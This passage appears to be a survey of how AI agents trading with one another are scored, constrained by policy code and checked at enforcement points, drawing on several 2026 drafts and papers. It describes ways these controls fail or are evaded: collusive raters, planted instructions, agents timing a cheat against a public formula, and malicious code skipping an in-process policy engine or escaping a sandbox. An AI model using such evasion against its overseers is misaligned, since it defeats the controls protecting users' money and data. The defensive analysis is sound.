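Chard and colleagues tested what happens when raters lie in Cairn, whose formula does not weight ratings by the rater's standing. In their simulation, agents repeatedly chose a peer, used it and rated it. The results are means over 100 random seeds. Raters that gave every peer a 0 caused almost no false alarms while they were a small minority. As they approached half of all raters, Cairn flagged nearly every honest agent as bad. Groups whose members praised each other escaped detection once they were in the majority. The simulation doesn't show how hard it would be to assemble such a majority, which depends on how easy it is to get new identities.

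### The cold-start problem

A new agent has no record, and a strict rule can stop it from ever getting one. Under the Beta rule, an agent needs 18 successes in a row to reach 0.95 and 198 to reach 0.995. Until then, A's company would refuse to pay the agent, and if other buyers wrote similar rules, the agent could not earn the successes it needs.

Designers disagree about what score a newcomer should start with. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) recommends between 0.40 and 0.60. It is an individual Internet-Draft for AGTP, a proposed protocol for communication between agents, and is labelled an early working draft that expires on 30 December 2026. Cairn gives an unrated agent 0.5 with a confidence of zero. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) is a proposal from Ericsson for scoring the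 tools that agents use to run mobile networks. It gives a new tool 100 out of 100 but keeps it in a "Learning" state for at least seven days. A rule that checked only the score against a threshold would treat the new tool as fully trusted.

Chard and colleagues' simulation suggests that strict thresholds cause a problem beyond the one with newcomers. When agents chose peers at random, Cairn identified persistently bad agents with an F1 score of 1.00. When agents favoured well-rated peers but sometimes tried others, it scored 0.94. But when agents used only peers with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2, the F1 score fell to 0.07, because nobody used the doubtful agents and so nobody rated them. The filter may still have protected those who applied it, since F1 measures only whether Cairn labelled the agents correctly. But A's payment rule is such a filter, and if every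 buyer used one, the shared record would stop improving.

One solution is for A's company to let any agent with a valid credential take $20 trial orders without access to the order file. Eighteen of these orders would put at most $360 at risk in total, less than the single $500 payment B asked for. However, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, success on easy tasks may be weak evidence of how an agent will perform on harder ones.

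### Passing distrust along

When one agent or tool turns out to be unreliable, those that depend on it may be unreliable too. Sharma and colleagues address this for networks where one vendor's agents use another vendor's tools and may never hear that the other vendor has stopped trusting them. Their score subtracts weighted penalties from full marks:

score = max(0, 100 − Σ w_i p_i)

Each penalty p_i runs from 0 to 100, and the weights w_i add up to 1. The five penalties cover drift from approved settings, access outside the declared scope, harm to network performance, inconsistent recommendations and other anomalies. In the paper's example, a faulty update makes a tool's recommendations drift, which brings a penalty of 60. With a weight of 0.3, this lowers the score by 18 points, from 100 to 82. A drop in network performance takes off another 10 points and an anomaly takes off 3, leaving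 a score of 69.

When its score falls below 70, the tool moves from "Trusted" to "Monitored". Below 50 it becomes "Restricted" and can only read data, and below 20 the system revokes it. To return to "Trusted", a monitored tool needs 14 days without an anomaly and a score of at least 80. The proposal deliberately makes demotion gradual. Even if a score drops from 80 to 20 at once, the tool moves only to "Monitored", where it keeps all its abilities. It must stay there for 24 hours before restriction and then wait four more hours before revocation, unless the operator changes the policy. This delay makes sense for a tool that gives slightly worse antenna settings after an update, but it would be a bad rule for the order file, which B could copy in a second.

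The loss also spreads to tools that depend on the faulty one, halving at each step and stopping after three. The 18-point penalty takes 9 points from a direct dependant, 4.5 from the next tool and 2.25 from the one after that. A direct dependant that stood at 95 would fall to 86 and stay trusted. The damping prevents one fault from taking down a whole network, but a tool can lose points even if it has no fault of its own.

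Sharma and colleagues simulated three vendors with 15 agents and 30 tools, in 1,000 runs of 72 hours each. A degraded tool affected an average of 7.71 services when vendors had no trust system, 3.82 when each had a private one, 3.24 when they notified each other through separate bilateral links, and 3.01 under the proposal. Most of the improvement over private systems therefore comes from notifying other vendors at all. These figures depend heavily on the delays the researchers assumed, including an average time to notice a fault of about three hours without a trust system and 55 milliseconds with theirs. In 200 further simulated runs, the spreading penalty caught 91.7% of the affected tools, but 31.7% of the tools it restricted had not degraded. The researchers prefer this to missing a faulty tool, though a small supplier could lose customers because of a fault elsewhere.

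### One number or several

Suppose that B also had access to confidential files in ten of its 400 orders, and leaked them in two. If A's company pools the delivery and confidentiality records into 410 outcomes, B's Beta score is 0.97, which passes the 0.95 threshold. If it scores them separately, B gets 0.98 for delivery and 0.75 for confidentiality. The pooled score is an accurate average, but it hides the low confidentiality score, which is the only one that matters for the request to read the price list.

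Cairn lets raters score seven dimensions: accuracy, latency, cost, reliability, safety, and how efficiently an agent uses text and working memory. Hood's draft lets issuers publish separate scores for an agent's identity strength, available attestations, behavioural history, peer reputation and policy compliance. In the draft's example, an agent that scores only 0.70 for behavioural history gets 0.78 overall, partly because it scores 0.95 for identity. Hood recommends letting a poor identity or attestation score dominate the total, so that high scores elsewhere can't offset it. That helps against an impostor, but B's identity is impeccable and the doubt is about its conduct.

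Records can also be specific to a type of task. An agent that fixes software bugs well may be a poor security auditor, and an automated test is weaker evidence of good work than an expert's review. Tomašev and colleagues discuss one approach that replaces a general reputation with signed credentials for particular abilities, such as translating legal documents.

A single score is practical because agents can compare it quickly and policy authors need only one threshold. Separate records also leave less evidence in each category. B has made 400 deliveries, but its discretion has been tested only ten times, and a newcomer would have to build a record in every category. However, pooling the records only substitutes evidence about deliveries for the missing evidence about confidentiality. A's company would do better to require a minimum in each category relevant to the request and use an overall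 score only to sort candidates.

Even a single-number score from one system is hard to use in another. Hood's scores run from 0 to 1, Sharma and colleagues' from 0 to 100, and Microsoft's scores for agents from 0 to 1,000. Rescaling them is easy, but systems may also start new agents at different levels, such as 0.5 in one and the maximum in another. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* notes that ERC-8004 doesn't even set fixed units or ranges for its ratings, so users can't tell which ones are comparable.

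### Who does the calculation

Hood models trust scores on credit ratings. Competing issuers would collect evidence about agents, calculate scores with their own formulas and sign the results. The draft fixes only the format: a number from 0 to 1, the time of the calculation, optional dimensions and the issuer's signature over all of these. Because the signature covers the time, B can't pass off an old score as new, and A can reject one that is too old for the purpose. Hood recommends a maximum age of 24 hours for read-only queries, five minutes for changes to outside systems and 30 seconds for purchases.

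These limits give less protection than they seem to. The draft advises issuers to refresh the scores of agents that make purchases at least every five minutes. An issuer that refreshed exactly that often would have a score valid for purchases for only 30 seconds of each five-minute period. More importantly, the timestamp shows when the score was calculated, not how old the evidence is, so B could have been idle for three months and still present a score that is ten seconds old.

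The larger objection is that A has to believe the issuer. Hood concedes that an attacker who controls an issuer's systems can sign any score for any agent, and that the protocol can't prevent this. The draft suggests consulting several independent issuers and encourages each to publish a description of its method, but it also treats the formula as the issuer's intellectual property.

Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, wants outsiders to be able to repeat the calculation. Kroehl's company, MolTrust, runs a system in which both parties sign a record of each interaction and a public blockchain stores a fingerprint of the records. What anyone can recompute, however, is narrower than the title suggests. It is a test of whether a marketplace or consortium has followed its own published rules for admission. The test has five conditions, and all must hold:

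- Enough time has passed since the organisation published its thresholds.
- Enough parties rely on the rules, after a check for fake identities.
- These parties belong to enough independent groups.
- No single party exceeds a cap on its share of the votes.
- No single group exceeds a cap on its share of the total.

If a rule depends on how many independent parties have joined, someone has to count them, and whoever does so can lie. Kroehl calls this the oracle problem. If the data is public and the formula is fixed, anyone can do the count. But the test doesn't cover MolTrust's trust score for agents, which Kroehl describes as "registry-computed", and one organisation runs the registry.

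Mathematically, a trust score can be recomputable. If B's 400 outcomes were public, A could calculate 393/402 itself and wouldn't need anyone to sign the result. Cairn comes fairly close, because replaying its log of ratings reproduces its scores exactly, though its operators store the log. In Gao and colleagues' design, members of the shared ledger could repeat the averaging, but they would still depend on the language model that judged each skillset.

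Recomputing a score confirms only that it follows from the record, so any gaps in the log affect everyone who repeats the calculation. A public record also exposes the dealings of B's earlier customers, and a public formula lets a dishonest agent work out how many clean orders it needs before it can cheat and still keep a good score. An issuer can instead use confidential evidence and a secret formula, but then A can't tell a careful score from a careless or bought one. If customers agree to publish outcomes, the recomputable score seems clearly better for A, because A doesn't have to trust the issuer. Otherwise, A can compare scores from several issuers, although issuers that use the same incomplete log will all make the same mistake.

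## Writing rules that a machine can check

A request reaches the decision point as a set of attributes: who is asking, the action they want to take, its target, and other facts such as the amount or the counterparty's score. The decision point compares these attributes with the rules and returns allow, deny or, in some systems, escalate, which sends the request to a person.

Recent work on agents mostly uses two languages for such rules, Rego and Cedar. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine. Cedar is an open-source authorisation language from Amazon Web Services. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses Cedar partly because it is easy for people to read and programs can check its policies for contradictions before deployment.

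Cedar denies every request unless a "permit" rule matches it, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides all permits. Adding a prohibition can therefore never widen access. In Rego, the policy writer has to code both principles explicitly. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, warn that without the line that makes denial the default, a request that matches no rule produces an undefined result. A carelessly written enforcement point may treat an undefined result as permission.

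### A rule for paying B

Suppose A's company lowers its score threshold for payments from 0.95 to 0.9, so that a newcomer qualifies under the Beta rule after eight successes in a row instead of 18. It also adds a condition: A may not pay an outsider after reading customer data in the same session, because a payment has a free-text reference line that could carry the data out. In Cedar, the rule might look like this:

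```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"A",
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource
) when {
  context.payee_score >= 90 &&
  context.payee_credential_valid &&
  context.amount_usd <= 500 &&
  !context.customer_data_read
};
```

In Cedar, the "principal" is whoever makes the request, here agent A, not the organisation behind the agent. The score is in hundredths so the rule can compare whole numbers. The "&&" signs mean all four conditions must hold, and the "!" means "not".

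Cedar itself only returns allow or deny. To escalate, A's company could write a second rule for the action "ask a manager", identical except for a limit of $2,000, and have the enforcement point try it whenever the first rule denies a payment. Three requests would then turn out as follows:

| Request | B's score | Credential | Amount | Customer data read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order | 0.98 | valid | $500 | no | allow |
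| Larger order | 0.98 | valid | $800 | no | escalate |
| Ordinary order, after A opened a customer list | 0.98 | valid | $500 | yes | deny |

The third request fails under both rules even though nothing about B has changed. Cedar relies on other programs to verify the credential, fetch the score and track what A has read. As Mondl and colleagues note, Cedar is stateless by design, so the last condition works only if something outside the engine records the earlier read.

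### Harmless steps that add up to a leak

Without that last condition, A could read the customer list, which it may need for its work, and then email B, which it also needs to do. A rule that considers one action at a time has to allow both or forbid one of them permanently. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, use almost the same example, a database read followed by an outside email, to argue that policies should apply to paths. In their model, each policy is a function π:

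π(agent, path so far, proposed action, shared state) = probability of a violation

The path so far lists the completed steps with their inputs and outputs. The shared state holds facts about the organisation's other agents, for example that one of them has opened the files of a confidential deal. The function must be deterministic so that an auditor who reruns it on the same inputs gets the same answer. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the path and always returns 0 or 1. A prompt that tells A not to email customer data doesn't count as a policy in this model because it can't block the email.

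One of their example policies scores a message to an outside party by dividing the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has touched by the maximum sensitivity. Suppose the product catalogue has a sensitivity of 1 out of 5 and the customer list has a sensitivity of 4. An email from A to B would then score 0.2 if A had read only the catalogue and 0.8 if it had also read the list. The engine might allow the first email and hold the second until a person approves it.

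If several policies apply, the engine combines their results:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, so the engine may block an action that every policy rates as low-risk. The formula also treats violations as independent, so if five policies react to the same customer list, it counts the same danger five times. In the existing implementation by Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work, the scores are severity ratings, and nobody has checked whether 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of a violation. The paper reports no experiments. For now, its list of inputs seems more useful than its probabilities, especially since, according to the paper, most policies in practice will likely be yes-or-no tests on the path.

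The engine can use the history without rereading the whole path before every action. It can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far, the number of steps and whether a person has approved, and update them in constant time. However, someone has to choose these values in advance, and a new rule can't use a fact that the engine didn't keep.

When agents share state, two of them may act at the same moment, and one may send its email before the engine has registered what the other has read. Preventing this means making agents wait for each other. The full log also contains the sensitive data that the rules protect, so Kaptein and colleagues suggest restricting access to the log's contents more tightly than access to the engine's decisions. Their model covers only one organisation, so it can't follow a file once B has it.

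A single flag is also crude, because once A has read one customer's address, the rule above blocks every later payment in the session, even those unrelated to that customer. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tracks the data more precisely with Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from recorded ones. A Datalog rule can state that a document is confidential if it derives from a confidential document, however many steps back, and evaluation always ends with a single answer. But it is often unclear what derives from what, because a language model may draw on anything it has read. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) handles this uncertainty by attaching probabilities to the recorded facts and carrying them through the derivation.

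Many agents may not need anything this elaborate. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examined the requirements in three agent benchmarks and found that simple checks could handle most of the ones that a program could enforce. The few that needed more were still simple, such as blocking all other tools until the user has authenticated.

### Delegated authority can only shrink

A could also get around a rule by asking another agent to act for it. If A may read prices but not send email, it could pass the price list to a helper that may send it. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by computing the helper's authority from both agents' settings. The helper gets only the tools and data that both agents may use, and the smaller of the two budgets. It must meet the stricter of the two assurance levels,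 which determine how much checking and logging an action requires. The helper needs human approval for an action if either agent's settings require it.

Suppose A hires a shipping agent, which in turn hires a tracking agent:

| | Assurance level | Tools | Data | Budget | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | search, pay | orders, prices | $500 | yes |
| Shipping agent, own settings | medium | search, pay, email | orders, customers | $800 | no |
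| Shipping agent, working for A | high | search, pay | orders | $500 | yes |
| Tracking agent, own settings | low | search, email | orders, prices | $100 | no |
| Tracking agent, working for the shipping agent | high | search | orders | $100 | yes |

Both helpers can normally send email, but neither may do so on A's behalf, because A can't. The tracking agent also loses access to prices, because the shipping agent that hired it never had that access. Tripathi and colleagues prove that this combination is the least restrictive one that satisfies both agents' policies.

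When A hires several helpers at once, the algebra also requires A to reserve part of its remaining budget for each helper, so that the reserved amounts and whatever A keeps for itself never add up to more than $500. Taking the smaller budget alone would let three helpers with a limit of $500 each spend $1,500 between them.

The main drawback is that agents often hire others for abilities they lack. If A can't book couriers, the intersection removes booking from the shipping agent's tools too, so A's company would have to grant A a permission that A never uses directly. The intersection also relies on everyone describing tools and data in the same way. That is realistic on one company's platform, for which Tripathi and colleagues designed the algebra, but less so between A's company and an unknown supplier.

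They compared their system with one that used role-based permissions and a list of allowed tools, on 1,936 actions:

| | Roles and allowed tools | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions stopped or restricted | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Safe actions stopped or restricted | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Delegations that lowered the assurance level | 31 of 188 | 0 of 188 |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median time per check | 38 ms | 71 ms |

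The researchers built the workload themselves and defined an unsafe action as one that breaks at least one of the algebra's own conditions. The simpler system doesn't check several of those conditions, so it was bound to do worse. The results do show that the stricter rules reduced speed and the number of completed tasks relatively little, at least on this workload.

### Evidence for one act instead of a standing score

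All the rules so far could use a trust score, but A can't tell from B's score of 0.98 whether the goods in this order exist. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes a scheme that needs no score, modelled on how institutions control consequential acts by people. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration, and an excellent career doesn't replace any of these.

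Applied to A's payment, the scheme would work like this:

1. A declares that it wants to pay B $500 for a certain order. A central service, the hub, issues a random identifier for this act and lists the evidence it requires.
2. A collects signed statements from independent attesters. The carrier might confirm that it has collected the goods, and a bank that the account belongs to the supplier. Each statement contains the identifier and an expiry time.
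3. The hub checks that every signature is valid, that every statement refers to this payment, and that none is missing or out of date.
4. The hub applies a fixed policy to the attested facts, with denial as the default. If the policy permits the payment, the hub makes it or gives A a narrow, signed permission to do so.

A has no authority to pay on its own, and it can't forge the statements because it lacks the attesters' keys. One of Salfeld-Nebgen's worked examples, again in Cedar, lets an agent release new software only if the tests have passed and cover at least 80% of the code, at least two reviewers have approved it, no review comments remain open, and a scan has found no serious vulnerabilities. The hub also signs a receipt for each completed act, and a later policy can require that receipt as evidence.

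This approach avoids several weaknesses of scores. A newcomer with no history can trade at once if the carrier confirms that it has the goods. An agent's 392 good orders don't help it if the goods for this order don't exist. A supplier that replaces B's model gains nothing from the old model's record. If someone hijacks A with a planted instruction to pay for an order that doesn't exist, the payment still fails, because no honest carrier will confirm the shipment.

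But somebody has to build and run the attesting services, and each act has to wait for all of them. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that this may be disproportionate for routine operations, and it would make little sense for a $20 trial order. The facts can also change between the check and the act. A short expiry time limits this risk but requires collecting evidence more often. The proof of concept includes no measurements of delay, cost or resistance to attack.

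The scheme also depends heavily on the attesters, because a validly signed statement can be false. A still needs a reason to trust the carrier, usually the carrier's reputation. That may be a good trade, because a few well-known carriers and banks are easier to assess than thousands of unknown agents, but the system still relies on standing reputation.

More fundamentally, attesters can only confirm facts that already exist. They can confirm that the goods have left the warehouse, but nobody can attest today that B will keep A's prices confidential next month. To protect the order file, A still has to rely on B's record or on a deposit that B would lose by disclosing the prices, or else withhold the file. Per-act evidence seems clearly better than a score for large payments and other acts whose conditions an outsider can check, but a score is still useful for small payments and promises about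 future conduct.

### Errors in turning prose into code

Companies usually write their policies in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into code. Language models increasingly do this work. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, both at Apple, had a Claude model translate 372 English access rules into Rego. With a single prompt, only 15.3% of the rules became code that compiled, met style checks and passed tests of what it should allow and refuse. The figure was 50.3% when the model first extracted the parts of each rule and programs then checked the code and sent errors back.

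Most of the gap arose because the single prompt produced code for only 77 rules and the longer process for 206. On the 77 that both attempted, the success rates were 74.0% and 90.9%. A missing rule is relatively easy to notice. The more dangerous errors are in code that runs without complaint, and Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy identify four:

- The code denies by default but contains no active prohibition, so another rule may still grant the access.
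- A condition such as "when assigned" disappears.
- A permission for one person, such as the assigned nurse, becomes a permission for all nurses.
- The default denial is missing, so the result may be undefined.

With the single prompt, five of the eight prohibitions among the 77 rules came out wrong. With the longer process, one did.

The tests may also make the translations look better than they are. In the longer process, the code and its tests come from the same reading of the sentence, so a misreading can pass unnoticed. Tests of what a policy should refuse are easy to pass, since a policy that refuses everything passes all of them. In *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy reported that a version of their system passed 98.9% of these tests but only 82.2% of the tests of what a policy should allow.

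Mondl and colleagues' results are similarly hard to interpret. They translated an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records into Cedar and replayed recorded runs. The generated rules covered more of the policy than an earlier hand-coded version, which implemented 23 of the 88 rules. But on ordinary tasks, they blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The agents may have broken the policy that often, or the rules may have been too strict to work with. The experiment did not measure whether the agents could still do their jobs.

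*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) compared the translations with the original sentences. The system it describes targets a NIST standard that stores policies as graphs. A language model fills in a fixed template for each sentence, and an ordinary program builds the policy from it. The result was faithful for 95.7% of 714 sentences, against 83.9% to 90.3% for the other methods tested. To find the remaining errors, the system turns each rule back into English and has a language model check whether the original sentence states it. This check sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person and caught 26 of the 31 errors.

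Some check of this kind on meaning appears to be essential. Habib and colleagues report that, in earlier work, tests of whether a policy was well formed caught only 9.2% of the errors of meaning that researchers had planted. Even a faithful translation can lose information when it is exported, because the policy language that their system exports to can't express conditions. The standard export keeps conditions only as comments, so a permission to read the order file "while an order is open" would apply at any time. A stricter export leaves out conditional permissions, which is safer but blocks legitimate requests.

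### Missing attributes and matters of judgement

A correct rule can still give the wrong answer if its inputs are wrong. If nobody has labelled A's customer list as customer data, the flag stays false when A reads it, and the rule allows the payment. Tripathi and colleagues' proofs therefore hold only if the inputs are correct. In their test, the policy algebra let 44 of 842 unsafe actions through, and they trace these to problems such as mislabelled documents, outdated information about services and missing risk tags. It did worst on attempts to break out of a restricted environment, stopping 34 of 43, because the system hadn't classified all the relevant commands.

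If a Cedar rule refers to an attribute that the request lacks, the engine reports an error and skips the rule. Skipping a permit leads to a denial, which is safe, but a skipped prohibition no longer blocks the requests it was written to stop. Cedar can catch many of these mistakes before deployment by checking rules against a declared list of attributes.

Some requirements don't reduce to attributes. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* found that formal rules could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements it examined. Suppose A's company has a policy of sharing customer data with suppliers "only when appropriate". The company could replace that phrase with a fixed rule, for example that agents may share the delivery address but never the phone number. That is easy to check, but it will be wrong when a courier needs to call the customer. The company could send every doubtful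 case to a manager, though Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers under time pressure may approve whatever they see. A second language model could judge each case, but its verdicts might vary from run to run, and text planted in a request could influence them.

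## Enforcing scores and rules between agents

A correct rule doesn't protect the order file or the bank account if an agent can reach them by a route that avoids the rule. The enforcement point has to be on every route to them, and it needs a default action when the score, the log or the decision point is unavailable.

### One exchange, step by step

B has a score of 0.98 and asks for the order file and $500. A's company requires 0.995 for the file and 0.9 for the payment.

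1. A sends B a random number, and B signs it and shows its credential. A refuses if either fails the check. B can demand the same proof from A and leave if it doesn't get it. If the list of revoked credentials is unreachable, A can't tell a valid credential from a cancelled one and should refuse.
2. A's company fetches B's score from an issuer and checks the signature and the time of calculation. The issuer may decline to score B at all. During an outage, A's company can reuse a stored score until it is too old. Under the 30-second limit that Hood recommends for purchases, payments would stop after half a minute.
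3. The decision point allows the payment and denies the file, and neither agent can overrule it. If the decision point is down, the enforcement point should refuse both requests.
4. The enforcement point releases the $500 and the delivery address for this one order. The bank and the file server can still refuse on their own grounds. If the enforcement point fails, neither agent should have another way to reach the money or the data.
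5. A logger records the request, the verdict and the policy version. B can refuse to sign a shared receipt. If the log is unreachable, A's company must either hold the payment or make one that leaves no record. Holding it seems right for $500, though not for a question about delivery times.
6. Once the goods have arrived, or failed to, A reports the outcome to the issuer, which can reject reports it finds unreliable. If the issuer is offline, A sends the report later, and other buyers see the old score in the meantime.
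7. If B misbehaves, A's company cancels B's permissions, and whoever issued B's credential can revoke it. B has no veto. Any buyer that the notice doesn't reach will go on trusting B until its own stored results expire.

A system fails closed if it refuses a request whenever a check can't be completed, and fails open if it lets the request through. Failing closed is safer, but it lets anyone who can disable the score issuer stop A's trade. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) compares both options in a system that monitors agents' signed activity records and intervenes when they break a rule. When attackers forged records, 1.3% of the forgeries got past the system if it failed closed and 18.4% if it failed open. Failing closed reduced availability by 8.2%. When attackers suppressed records, 7.7% of attempts got through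 either way, so failing closed brought no benefit and reduced availability by 11.5%. Pathak and Jain's system fails closed only for high-risk operations, which made up 18% of the total. A's company could likewise fail closed only for payments and confidential files.

### Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft released the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026, and it covers most of the steps above. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* lists cryptographic identities, a trust score from 0 to 1,000, and a policy engine that intercepts each action before the agent carries it out. The engine accepts rules in Rego and Cedar, so A's company could adapt its Cedar payment rule. Microsoft says the engine adds less than 0.1 milliseconds of delay in 99% of cases.

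Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification, sets out how one agent, A, would check another, B. Each agent has an identifier derived from its public key. A registry stores this identifier with the key, the agent's score and its permitted capabilities. A sends a random challenge that expires after 30 seconds, and B signs it. A's software checks that the response matches the challenge and arrived in time, that the registry lists B as active, and that the signature is valid for the registered key. It then checks that B's registered score meets the required minimum, 700 by default, and that B has any capabilities the task needs. It ignores the score B claims for itself. If any check fails, or if A has no registry configured, A rejects B.

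The registry limits the toolkit's use between strangers, because an unregistered agent fails before its conduct is checked. A's company and the supplier would first have to agree on a registry and on who may change the scores in it.

The score places an agent in one of five tiers. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* describes what agents in each tier can typically do:

| Score | Tier | Typical access | Meets the default minimum for peers |
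|---|---|---|---|
| 900–1,000 | Verified Partner | Full access, can delegate to other agents | yes |
| 700–899 | Trusted | Write access, sensitive data | yes |
| 500–699 | Standard | Read access, non-sensitive writes | no |
| 300–499 | Probationary | Read-only, with every action logged | no |
| 0–299 | Untrusted | Blocked or confined to a sandbox | no |

The specification starts a newly registered agent at 500, so other agents reject it by default. The guide starts an agent at 600 with a verified sponsor and at 450 without one. It also caps gains at 50 points a day and requires seven days of observation before a promotion, so a newcomer needs at least a week to reach 700. B might not need outside customers to reach that score, because it depends on policy compliance and completed tasks rather than peer ratings. That eases the cold-start problem, but A may then rely on records from B's work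 inside the supplier's company.

The guide calculates the score from four components, each between 0 and 1,000:

score = 0.35 × compliance + 0.25 × task success + 0.25 × behaviour + 0.15 × identity

Each policy violation takes 50 points off compliance, and each detected anomaly takes 200 off behaviour. If B had a perfect score and emailed A's price list to a competitor, and the system counted the leak as both a violation and an anomaly, B's overall score would fall by 17.5 + 50 = 67.5 points after weighting, to about 932, which is still in the top tier. It takes 18 policy violations to bring a perfect score below 700. Under the guide, however, an anomaly also triggers immediate suspension whatever the agent's score, and an agent that a person reinstates restarts at 300.

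But the anomaly has to be detected first. The specification's monitor quarantines an agent after more than 100 calls in a minute, 20 failed calls in a row, or ten attempts to use capabilities it doesn't have, so a single successful email to a competitor would not trigger a quarantine.

The score also decays when an agent is idle. In *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a post on a Microsoft engineering blog, mosiddi (2026) calls this a critical feature and writes that an agent that went silent last week "gradually becomes untrusted". The guide describes much milder decay. An agent loses nothing in the first seven idle days and two points a day after that, and decay can't take a Verified Partner below 700. An agent with 950 points would still have 784 after 90 idle days, enough to pass the default check.

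Microsoft's documents disagree on other points too:

- The specification calculates the score from five components and the guide from four.
- The specification releases an agent from quarantine automatically after 15 minutes, but the guide requires a person to reinstate it.
- mosiddi describes four "execution rings", levels of privilege that depend on the score, and puts the minimum for the third at 400. In a tutorial, Microsoft puts it at 500.
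- According to the post, new agents start in the lowest ring, although the default score of 500 would put them in the one above.
- A server that offers the toolkit's trust checks over MCP has a default minimum of 500, according to Microsoft, so it would accept a newcomer that the standard handshake rejects.

Companies can configure most of these values, so a score of 700 means little to A unless A knows which version and settings produced it.

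Even the strictest set of thresholds the guide suggests for particular actions requires only 300 points for reading data but 700 for sending email. Reading a confidential price list should require more points than sending email, so A's company would have to set a separate threshold for the order file.

### How long a stale approval lasts

After a successful handshake, A's software stores the result for 15 minutes, although A can demand a fresh check at any time. The software also keeps a record of B with the score from the handshake. When A later gives B a task, the software compares this stored score with the minimum. Microsoft's specified steps for this comparison do not include checking the record's age or querying the registry again. If B passes at 10:00 and the registry lowers B's score at 10:01, A may therefore keep dealing with B until someone revokes B in A's own records or forces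 a new handshake. The specification is stricter about agent cards, the signed profiles that agents publish. For these cards, the software must check the revocation list every time and may not cache the answer.

To revoke B, A's software sets B's stored score to zero and marks B as unverified, but keeps the record for auditors. This changes only A's own records, so other buyers need to learn of the revocation some other way. A's company can also cancel every permission that a compromised agent has granted to others. *AgentKernel*, a proposed operating system for agents, goes further and invalidates the identities of all the helpers below a revoked agent at once.

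### Getting round the check

The toolkit's trust checks fail closed, but its policy engine doesn't always. According to Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model*, the engine allows every action if nobody has loaded a policy. Rules that refer to tools by name can also miss a tool registered under an unexpected name. A strict mode that denies unrecognised actions prevents both problems. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* adds that the toolkit doesn't connect individually permitted actions, so it wouldn't by itself stop A from reading the customer list and then emailing B.

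Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the more basic objection in *AgentKernel* that the toolkit's policy engine runs in the same process as the agent and shares its memory. Malicious code that the agent loads could therefore change the rules or skip the call to the engine. They also point out that checking a tool's parameters doesn't control what the tool then does, which may include starting another program whose actions the engine doesn't monitor.

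Microsoft largely accepts this. It describes the toolkit as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation" (quoted by Zou and colleagues), and in a developer post Microsoft (2026) presents running everything "in the same process" as a convenience. According to the AgentMesh specification, an attacker who can write to the memory holding A's records of its peers can forge valid ones, because the key that protects them is stored there too. According to the overview *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, the project's documentation recommends running agents in separate containers, which isolate programs on the same machine from one another. mosiddi describes a setup with the engine in its own container next to the agent's. This keeps the agent out of the engine's memory, but doesn't help if the agent's container can still reach the network directly.

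AgentKernel puts the checks in a separate program that also holds the agent's private key. The agent can reach language models, tools and stored data only through three interfaces the program controls. Before a tool starts, the program gives the operating system a list of what the tool may do, which also applies to any programs the tool starts. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the design fails if the agent keeps any route around these interfaces, such as a leftover database password.

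The possible places for a check have different weaknesses:

| Where the check runs | Main advantage | How an agent could still cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Library in the agent's process | Sees each tool call in full and is easy to install | Code in the same process changes or skips the check |
| Gateway on the network | Works even if the company can't change the agent's code | The agent uses a route that the gateway doesn't cover |
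| Operating system of the agent's machine | Sees which files and programs the agent opens | Whoever controls the machine switches the check off |
| Service that holds the data | Applies to every caller, including strangers | The agent misuses the data after receiving it |

Aviatrix, which sells cloud firewalls, offers an example of a gateway. It claims its plug-in turns a Microsoft policy file into firewall rules, so an agent that ignores its policy still can't reach a forbidden tool. But rules about destinations wouldn't stop A from sending the price list to a permitted destination.

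The best place to enforce rules on the order file is the server that holds it. The supplier controls B's machine, so A's company can't install a library or a monitor there, but it can make its own server refuse B's requests. A's own actions, such as payments and emails, also need a check outside A's process.

### A test of checks on the receiving side

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) uses no trust score and leaves each decision to the organisation that owns the data. Each organisation certifies its own agents, and partners exchange only the public keys they need to verify the certificates. A program outside the language model checks the request's signature and certificate. It then compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with an approved version, and applies fixed rules to every database call.

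They simulated a federation of eight organisations with university offices such as admissions and financial aid, and ran the attacks on two of them. There were 14 attacks, which they tried on five language models with five wordings and three repeats each. A panel of language models judged whether each attack had been stopped. The researchers added the checks one at a time:

| Checks in force | Attacks stopped |
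|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Identity | 49% |
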